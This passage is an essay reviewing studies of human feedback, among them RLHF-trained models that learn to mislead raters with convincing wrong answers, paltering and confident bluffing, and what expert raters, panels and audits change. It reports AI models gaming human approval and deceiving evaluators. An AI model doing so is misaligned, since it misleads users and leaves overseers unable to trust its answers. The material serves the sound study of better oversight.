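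The programs contained no citations or credentials. The students tested them, but their tests were too easy. One student was certain that a wrong program was right because it passed all four tests the student wrote, but it passed only 26.8% of the official tests. Training had also removed some of the careless mistakes that students looked for first and made the wrong programs harder to read.

The students' relevant skill did not prevent the increase, probably because training had rewarded the model for programs that passed the kind of test the students tended to write. A senior programmer, or the same students with an hour per program, might have written harder tests. Wen and colleagues did not compare skill levels or time limits, which they mention as a limitation.

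The researchers also trained a model on true correctness and had raters judge 160 of the 250 questions again. Correctness improved, and the false-positive rate rose much less than it had when training rewarded substitutes for correctness. This suggests that the convincing errors came from what the training rewarded, and that training doesn't always produce them.

### Faults in the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) wanted to build on this experiment but came to doubt it, as they explain in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* When they repeated the training for the reading task, their models learned to give a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They traced this to the original code, which cut each passage to its first 482 tokens during training. GPT-4o classified the shortened passage as insufficient to answer the question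 in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model received none of the passage.

A reward model without access to the passage can score only how plausible an argument sounds, so the language model can raise its score only through something like the shared bonus *b* that raters give to references. Since the language model also usually couldn't determine the right answer, it is unsurprising that it became more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

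Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full passages, a newer language model (Llama 3.1) and an instruction to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not run this test on the programming version, where the experiment's code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the solutions, which may have encouraged the dense style that students found hard to read.

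According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team regards the missing text as part of the design, because real raters can't check long documents either. That is true of some rating work, but the team's 2024 paper describes its training as standard practice and, as Chandna and colleagues point out, never mentions that text was cut.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the experiment, so the original false-positive rates still show how paid raters judged those answers. But they are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such answers. A model that is right 72% of the time could still be very convincing when it is wrong. If raters approved 70.2% of its wrong answers, as they did with the original trained model, about 20 of every 100 answers would be both wrong and approved. With 49% accuracy and the original false-positive rate before training, the figure would be about 24.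 Even in this pessimistic case, raters would approve fewer wrong answers overall, although each one would be harder for them to catch.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that training for approval encourages misleading language. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers received the top rating, which the paper describes as a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the trained model produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). These figures describe the answers and their ratings, not how often a person would approve a false claim.

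### Assertive answers

Training changed many features of the answers at once, but Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied fewer in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They gave language models hidden instructions to respond cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. In two other instructions, they told the models to use either simple words or long words and technical terms. The models summarised news articles, described products and answered how-to questions.

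Crowd workers recruited through the website Prolific marked whether each answer contained a factual error. As a check, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo themselves carefully annotated a subset of the answers. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found an error.

| Instruction to the model | Crowd workers | Researchers | Crowd rate ÷ researchers' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
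| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Technical terms | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

If every error the crowd reported was real, the crowd missed about 43% of the faulty cautious answers and 91% of the faulty assertive ones. Technical language made much less difference. The professional tone of a medical answer usually combines confidence with jargon, and these results suggest confidence has more influence on raters. The two are hard to separate completely, because raters also tended to find simply worded answers less assertive.

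The researchers annotated only 300 answers themselves, about 60 per instruction, so their figures are imprecise. The difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be due to chance, and assertive answers may not generally contain more errors than cautious ones. The crowd's fall from 7.1% to 2.2% is based on several times as many answers and is unlikely to be due to chance.

The instructions also changed what the answers claimed. Cautious answers were shorter and made fewer factual statements. Models told to be cautious refused 24% of requests, versus 3.5% without an instruction, and the comparison excludes refusals. It therefore doesn't strictly measure the effect of a cue.

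Hosking and colleagues put "expert" in quotation marks when they describe their own annotations. They were researchers in language technology, not specialists in the articles and products, and they knew what the experiment was about. They therefore differed from the crowd workers mostly in checking answers carefully rather than hurriedly. They told the crowd workers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but paid them £0.60 for each pair of answers. Median pay was above £13 an hour, so a typical worker apparently spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error.

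In another part of the study, crowd workers saw some answers beside the wrong request. They marked these answers as less factual, even though they were told to judge the facts regardless of the request. A bad overall impression seems to have affected their judgment of the facts, much as a famous name may have improved finance reviewers' opinion of a paper's tables.

Assertive answers also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68, but this may be because good answers sound more assertive. Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models whose answers received equally high scores. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, since the models also differed in other ways.

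They suggest that trained annotators with better incentives might reduce these problems. Wen and colleagues later screened their raters and paid them more for correct verdicts, but the raters still approved 41% to 47% of the wrong answers to reading questions before RLHF had begun. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose, but screening and bonuses don't remove the problem when raters have only three minutes.

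### Suggestions shown to annotators

Some developers save effort by having a model propose labels, which people then review. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 crowd workers. The workers read excerpts from community conversations, mostly about health and vaccination, and picked from a list the themes that each excerpt mentioned. Some worked alone and others saw GPT-4's suggestions. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

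| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that a majority also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's measured performance (F1 score) | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of right labels that it finds. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns. Its score rose only because the human labels used as the standard had moved toward its suggestions. A developer who measured the model this way would wrongly conclude that it had improved by a large amount.

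The higher agreement among annotators is misleading for a similar reason. Annotators who have all seen the same suggestion are not judging independently, so their agreement is a weaker sign of reliable labels than developers often take it to be. The suggestions didn't save time, but they made annotators more confident that they had understood the task.

Marking the suggestions as coming from an AI made little difference. Overlap with GPT-4 was in the same range whether the suggestions appeared as plain text, as text marked as AI-generated, or as labels highlighted in advance. Similarly, in the X-ray experiment, the named source of the advice had no detectable effect on physicians' decisions.

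The themes were matters of interpretation, so the experiment measures how the suggestions influenced people and can't show that they made people less accurate. A suggestion may sometimes have pointed out a theme that someone had overlooked, but it also changed what an analyst would conclude. Annotators found that 4 of 200 excerpts mentioned basing vaccine decisions on data when they worked alone, and 19 when they had suggestions.

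Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether specialists would follow the suggestions less and reject them when they should. The mammogram experiment gives some reason to doubt that expertise would remove the effect, although the most experienced radiologists resisted it better.

### Experts and crowd workers

Some recent studies compare experts with crowd workers, though not on answers from a model before and after RLHF. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), both groups annotated the same conversations. In 48% of the conversations where the median expert found a reply dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought it validated the other person's emotions or showed understanding. That figure overstates how often a typical crowd worker disagreed with the experts, because it counts every case with at least one dissenter. If three people each independently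 disagreed with the experts 20% of the time, at least one would disagree in 49% of cases.

Experts don't check everything either. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), domain experts tested a system that answers questions about scientific papers. All of them compared its answers with the papers, but only one in ten deliberately checked whether the citations were correct. Others found wrong citations by accident. The paper suggests that the experts were short of time and didn't know that language models often invent references. Like the computing students, they seem to have looked mainly for the errors they expected.

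A comparison of experts and lay people also depends on who counts as an expert. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked people to work out whether "they" was singular or plural in a text. Crowd workers who claimed expertise in English were right 68.5% of the time, those who didn't 69.0%, and local students with expertise in English 80.8%. The paper suggests that the recruitment website may not have made clear that expertise meant linguistics. A study that relies on such self-descriptions could find no difference between experts and lay people because few of its experts have the relevant training.

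## What changes when experts are hired to rate answers

Developers can hire subject experts to rate answers, hoping they will catch errors that fool other raters. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists expert labels, fact-checking, and answers based on retrieved documents as remedies for raters' preference for fluent wrong answers. A simple calculation suggests that using experts makes bluffing much less rewarding for a model, but may still leave it more rewarding than admitting uncertainty. Published accounts of expert rating often report how well experts agree, which is a poor guide to how often they approve wrong answers.

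### The incentive to bluff

Suppose that a model can't answer a question. It can bluff, with a confident answer and an impressive reference, or it can admit that it doesn't know. Let *a* be the approval rate for bluffs and *h* the approval rate for honest admissions. Developers usually combine approval with a penalty for departing from the starting model's behaviour, which keeps training from changing the model too drastically. If *p₀* is the starting model's probability of bluffing, *p* the trained model's and *s* the strength of the penalty, training with the standard penalty maximises:

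p × a + (1 − p) × h − s × [p × ln(p ÷ p₀) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − p₀))]

The part in square brackets is zero when *p* equals *p₀* and grows as the two move apart. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value of *p*:

p ÷ (1 − p) = [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)] × e^((a − h) ÷ s)

Training therefore multiplies the odds of bluffing by e^((a − h) ÷ s). The table uses invented numbers: a penalty strength of 0.1, an approval rate of 30% for honest admissions, and a starting model that bluffs 20% of the time.

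| Raters | Bluffs approved | Odds of bluffing multiplied by | Bluffing after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay | 65% | 33 | 89% |
| Experts | 35% | 1.6 | 29% |
| Experts with time to check | 15% | 0.22 | 5% |

Hiring experts prevents most of the increase in bluffing here, but the model still bluffs more than it did before training. Bluffing becomes less common only if *a* falls below *h*. The small remaining advantage also has a larger effect when the penalty is weak. If the penalty were one-seventh as strong, the experts' five-point difference would multiply the odds by 33, as the lay raters' 35-point difference does in the table.

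Experts who approve few bluffs can still encourage bluffing if they approve honest admissions of ignorance even less often. If they approved 35% of bluffs but only 10% of admissions, training would multiply the odds of bluffing by 12. If they still approved 35% of bluffs but approved 40% of admissions, training would cut those odds by about 40%, even though the experts were no better at spotting bluffs. Instructing raters to give credit for an honest "I don't know" may be an easy way to reduce the incentive to bluff.

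The approval rate for bluffs can also rise as the model adapts, because some bluffs are more convincing than others. Suppose experts approve 30% of ordinary bluffs and 70% of a more convincing kind, perhaps one that cites a real guideline for something it doesn't say. If one bluff in eight is of the more convincing kind, experts approve 35% overall, as in the table. Experts approve ordinary bluffs no more often than honest admissions, so training doesn't change the odds of an ordinary bluff relative to an admission, but it multiplies the odds of a more convincing one by e^4, or about 55. The model ends up bluffing 66% of the time, and experts approve 65% of its bluffs. The false-positive rate would rise during training, as it did for Wen and colleagues' raters, even though the experts hadn't changed.

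The calculation assumes that the reward equals the approval rate and that training continues until *p* reaches its best value. Real training often stops earlier and relies on a reward model's predictions, so the multipliers are only illustrative.

### Panels and shared errors

Asking several experts and taking the majority view seems like an obvious improvement. If three experts each approve 35% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, a majority approves:

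3 × 0.35² × 0.65 + 0.35³ = 0.28

If the same cue misleads all three experts on the same answers, the majority still approves 35% of bluffs. If their errors are independent, that rate falls by seven points, but the incentive to bluff may not weaken, because the panel votes on honest admissions too. A majority of three independent experts would approve only 22% of those, compared with 30% for one expert, so bluffs would lead by 6.6 points instead of 5. Voting also raises the approval rate for the most convincing bluffs. If each expert approves 70% of them, a majority approves 78%.

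Experts in the same field have plenty of reasons to make the same mistakes, such as having trained on the same textbooks and learned to trust the same journals. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions could also make raters' errors similar, though it offers this as a possibility to test. The usual formula for how many independent raters a group is worth, when *n* people's errors have a correlation of *r*, is:

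Effective number of raters = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

With a correlation of 0.5, ten raters are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of raters is worth more than two.

*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* shows both the benefit and the limit of voting. Its 48 annotators with claimed or known language expertise were right about 70% of the time on average, while their majority vote was right 86.2% of the time. With about 13 annotators judging each item, the vote should have been right more than 95% of the time if their mistakes had been independent and spread evenly across items and wrong options. Some items were harder, but annotators also shared a misunderstanding. The instructions classed "everyone" and "no one" as plural, and many annotators chose a different category, which led the paper to revise its scheme.

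Developers can also give better raters more weight. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that annotators differ in expertise, but the usual preference model treats them alike. One alternative estimates how closely each annotator's choices follow the answers' underlying quality. But if the analysis has to infer quality from those same choices, a bias the raters share will distort the estimates. For example, if nine of ten raters favour answers with references, the one who ignores references will look unreliable and get less weight.

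### Recruiting and screening

Asking people whether they are experts is a weak form of screening. In the pronoun study, which included no authority cues, crowd workers who claimed expertise in English did no better than the others. The local students scored higher than the crowd workers, but there were only seven students and the difference was not statistically significant. The study did not filter for a linguistics degree on the recruitment website because its age and sex requirements had already left too few candidates. Crowd workers earned £15 an hour, which is high for that website, so low pay probably doesn't explain their scores.

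OpenAI used much stricter screening for GDPval, a set of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations. The people who wrote the tasks needed at least four years' experience in their occupation and averaged 14 (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Fewer than 10% of applicants contributed tasks. OpenAI promoted the best task writers to review other people's tasks, and each task received five human reviews on average.

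OpenAI recruited more experts from the same occupations to grade the AI models. These experts compared unlabelled work by people and by models on 220 of the tasks, and justified their rankings in detail. Graders took an average of 109 minutes the first time they judged a task. That time costs $86 at median US wages, but Patwardhan and colleagues say that people this experienced probably cost more.

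Such grading is expensive. OpenAI collected nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 for each model, and the average comparison took over an hour. That is more than 1,980 hours of expert time per model, worth about $94,000 at the same wages. Training usually needs many more ratings than a test does, so developers are unlikely to pay for such careful grading of every answer.

The graders judged more than accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best overall results and was especially good at formatting and layout, GPT-5 at accuracy. Layout matters in a slide deck and graders could consider it, so this doesn't show that polish misled the experts. But training on such rankings would reward a professional appearance as well as correct work.

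Some developers have selected raters for qualities other than accuracy or agreement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how Anthropic chose crowd workers in 2022 mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with a model. These criteria may favour thoughtful people, but someone who writes interesting questions isn't necessarily good at checking the answers.

Ratings can change a great deal depending on which raters are excluded. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent annotators from RLHF data and found that the majority's verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. However, a consistent rater can still be inaccurate, for example by approving every answer that has a citation.

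### Agreement among experts

GDPval's graders agreed with one another 71% of the time, counting it as partial agreement when only one of them called a tie. Random choices between two options would agree half the time. When OpenAI had other experts re-examine the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to a human professional, they rated GPT-5's work as better 23% of the time. Some of this disagreement may be reasonable, since professionals can want different things from a report or a presentation.

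Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments from HealthBench, a test of AI answers to health questions, in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Its 186 physicians judged whether answers met particular written criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, nearly all of which had only two graders. They said that a criterion was met 77% of the time. Two physicians answering at random at that rate would have disagreed in about 35% of cases, so the actual agreement was clearly better than chance but far from complete.

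Stricter screening of physicians would probably not have reduced disagreement much. Differences in their general leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgments, and removing the votes of seven unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. The quality of the question mattered more. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when a question lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain and 13.4% when the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself. The questions may have differed in other ways, but supplying the missing details seems worth trying before hiring more physicians.

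In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of Chinese medical AI, physicians often disagreed about answers that were broadly plausible but did not state when a symptom becomes an emergency or when a drug is unsafe. A professional tone might be particularly persuasive in such cases because nothing in the answer is obviously wrong, though the test didn't examine this.

Agreement was much lower among the three psychiatrists who rated 360 chatbot responses about mental health in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Their intraclass correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and researchers usually want at least 0.40. This measure is near 0 when ratings mostly reflect the rater or chance, and 1 when they reflect only the response. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm, where mistakes are most dangerous.

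Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists had different priorities, such as safety, keeping the person engaged and respecting cultural context. Their average ratings differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. If one psychiatrist gives a response 5 and another gives it 1, the average of 3 describes neither view. If all the raters like a professional tone, averaging doesn't remove that shared preference, just as it doesn't remove the bonus *b* for references. Three raters are too few to show how common each view is in the profession.

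Experts agree more on questions they can answer from visible evidence. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, three experts' median weighted kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) was 0.77 on whether a reply gave practical advice and 0.29 on whether it communicated an understanding of the other person's feelings. Experts should likewise agree more on whether a cited trial tested the drug in question than on whether an answer is trustworthy.

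Even perfect agreement would not show that experts resist authority cues. Two physicians agree with each other whether they both reject a wrong answer or both approve it because it cites a respected journal. Researchers can distinguish these cases only by using answers of known accuracy. Many developers don't report agreement at all. Jafari and colleagues note that a review of major RLHF papers found no agreement figures in most of the papers' methods sections.

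### Audits of expert-written questions

Audits of benchmarks, the standard question sets for testing models, provide some evidence about how well experts check one another. Nobody added authority cues to the questions, so the audits concern only expert review in general. The benchmark Humanity's Last Exam contains 2,500 very hard questions written by subject specialists. The paper *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes two rounds of review, the first by people with graduate-level training and the second by organisers and experts.

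The research organisation FutureHouse audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions, using its own AI literature tool and independent specialists. According to Ríos (2025), published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about half. The rest were open to interpretation. The benchmark's organisers later did their own check and found a lower error rate of about 18%.

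Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam were told to spend no more than five minutes on the reasoning behind each answer. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that they did not have to check accuracy fully. A persuasive explanation from a fellow specialist could easily pass such a review, as it could in ordinary rating work.

But the error rate among published questions overstates how often experts get things wrong, because the organisers kept only questions that leading AI models failed. If 10% of submitted questions had a wrong official answer and models correctly answered 60% of the others, the organisers would discard 54 sound questions from every 100 submissions and keep 36. They would also keep the ten flawed ones, because a model that gave the true answer wouldn't match the official one. The share of flawed questions would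 then rise from 10% to 22% before any review. Training on approval selects in a similar way, because it favours the wrong answers that raters fail to catch.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, went through all 2,500 questions.

| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without changes | 668 | 27% |
| Revised and then passed | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

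This doesn't mean that 73% of the official answers were wrong, because some revisions corrected the question or the explanation, and the uncertain group includes questions outside the reviewers' expertise. The process took far more work than a five-minute review, since two independent teams of experts proposed each repair before others made the final decision.

AI models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or official answer had been wrong. Zhai and colleagues take this as a sign that the revisions worked. But the reviewers saw answers from several AI models while deciding what to change. Some of the improvement could come from experts moving toward the models' answers, as annotators moved toward GPT-4's suggestions in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment.

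### What each remedy changes

A developer can do several things besides hiring experts. The costs below assume GDPval's average wage of about $47 an hour, or about $8 for a ten-minute rating.

| Remedy | What it changes | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Match raters to the specialty | What the rater knows | A smaller pool of candidates and probably higher pay |
| Allow more time | How much the rater can check | $8 for every ten minutes |
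| Have raters answer first | Whether the rater forms an independent view | The time needed to produce an answer |
| Hide credentials | Whether the rater sees the cue | Very little |
| Open every source | Whether the rater sees the evidence | $12 for five sources at three minutes each |
| Insert known wrong answers | What the developer knows about the rater | $8 for each one, plus the cost of writing and checking it |

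The chest X-ray experiment gives some support for matching raters to the specialty, since radiologists were much better than other physicians at telling good advice from bad. But HealthBench physicians disagreed about as often inside their apparent specialty as outside it. This was a weak test, because Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the questions that physician had graded. It also measured disagreement, so it can't show whether specialists made fewer mistakes.

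None of the experiments above gave experts different amounts of time to rate the same answers, so the first table's drop from 35% to 15% in wrong answers approved remains an assumption. GDPval's graders often spent more than an hour and still disagreed, though perhaps about matters of taste. A developer could buy one half-hour rating for the price of three ten-minute ratings. If three independent experts approve 28% of wrong answers by majority, the half-hour rating catches more errors only if the extra time brings that expert's rate below 28%. If the same cues mislead all three experts, a majority vote doesn't lower the 35% rate, so any reduction from extra time makes the half-hour rating better.

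Having raters answer first made little difference to radiologists reading mammograms, and it may make some experts too hard on good answers. It is also expensive for long tasks. GDPval's tasks took a professional an average of 404 minutes, time worth $361, so doing the task before reviewing a model's attempt would raise the cost per task from $86 to $447. Answering first is much more practical when an expert can answer the question in a sentence.

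Hiding credentials is easy, and the finance reviewers' verdicts suggest that it would help with famous names, though the X-ray experiment found no such effect on physicians' decisions. A developer could remove claims such as "I have been a family doctor for twenty years" before raters see an answer, but would also have to remove them from the reward model's input. Otherwise the reward model might still favour answers that contain them, because it was never trained to ignore them.

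Professional tone is harder to hide. OpenAI removed the models' names from GDPval's files, but Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have recognised some models by their style. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Rewriting every answer in plain language would remove more of these signs, but it could also introduce errors or remove useful precision.

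Opening every source would catch invented references, which few experts in the study of scholarly question-answering deliberately looked for. The dermatologists' mistakes suggest that this wouldn't be enough when a real source only seems to support the answer. To reduce the work, raters could open one of five references at random and make the penalty for an unsupported one five times as large. The average penalty would be the same as if they had checked all five, although individual scores would be less reliable.

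Inserting known wrong answers is the only remedy in the table that directly measures raters' susceptibility. If half of the wrong answers carry an authority cue, the developer can estimate the cue effect among its own experts. But measuring one person takes many answers. For an expert who approves 35% of wrong answers, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points with 20 of them and about nine with 100. If 5% of an expert's work consists of known wrong answers, reaching 100 takes 2,000 ratings, or 333 hours at ten minutes each. Fifty experts rating 20 wrong answers each would give a margin of about three points for the group, if their judgments are independent.

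Cheaper checks may miss bad ratings. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped which text people had said they preferred, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. This suggests that asking raters to explain their choices may not reveal bad ones, since people may not remember what they chose or why. Wu also found that corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels used to train reward models halved the reward signal but hardly changed the usual accuracy measure.

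The developer also needs to make sure that the answers it labels as wrong really are wrong. If 18% of them were right, a perfect expert would appear to approve 18% of wrong answers, and the developer might dismiss experts who had caught its labeling mistakes. Several specialists should check each answer without a short time limit. The developer would also need new wrong answers after each round of training, because the old ones wouldn't include the kinds of error the model had since learned to make.
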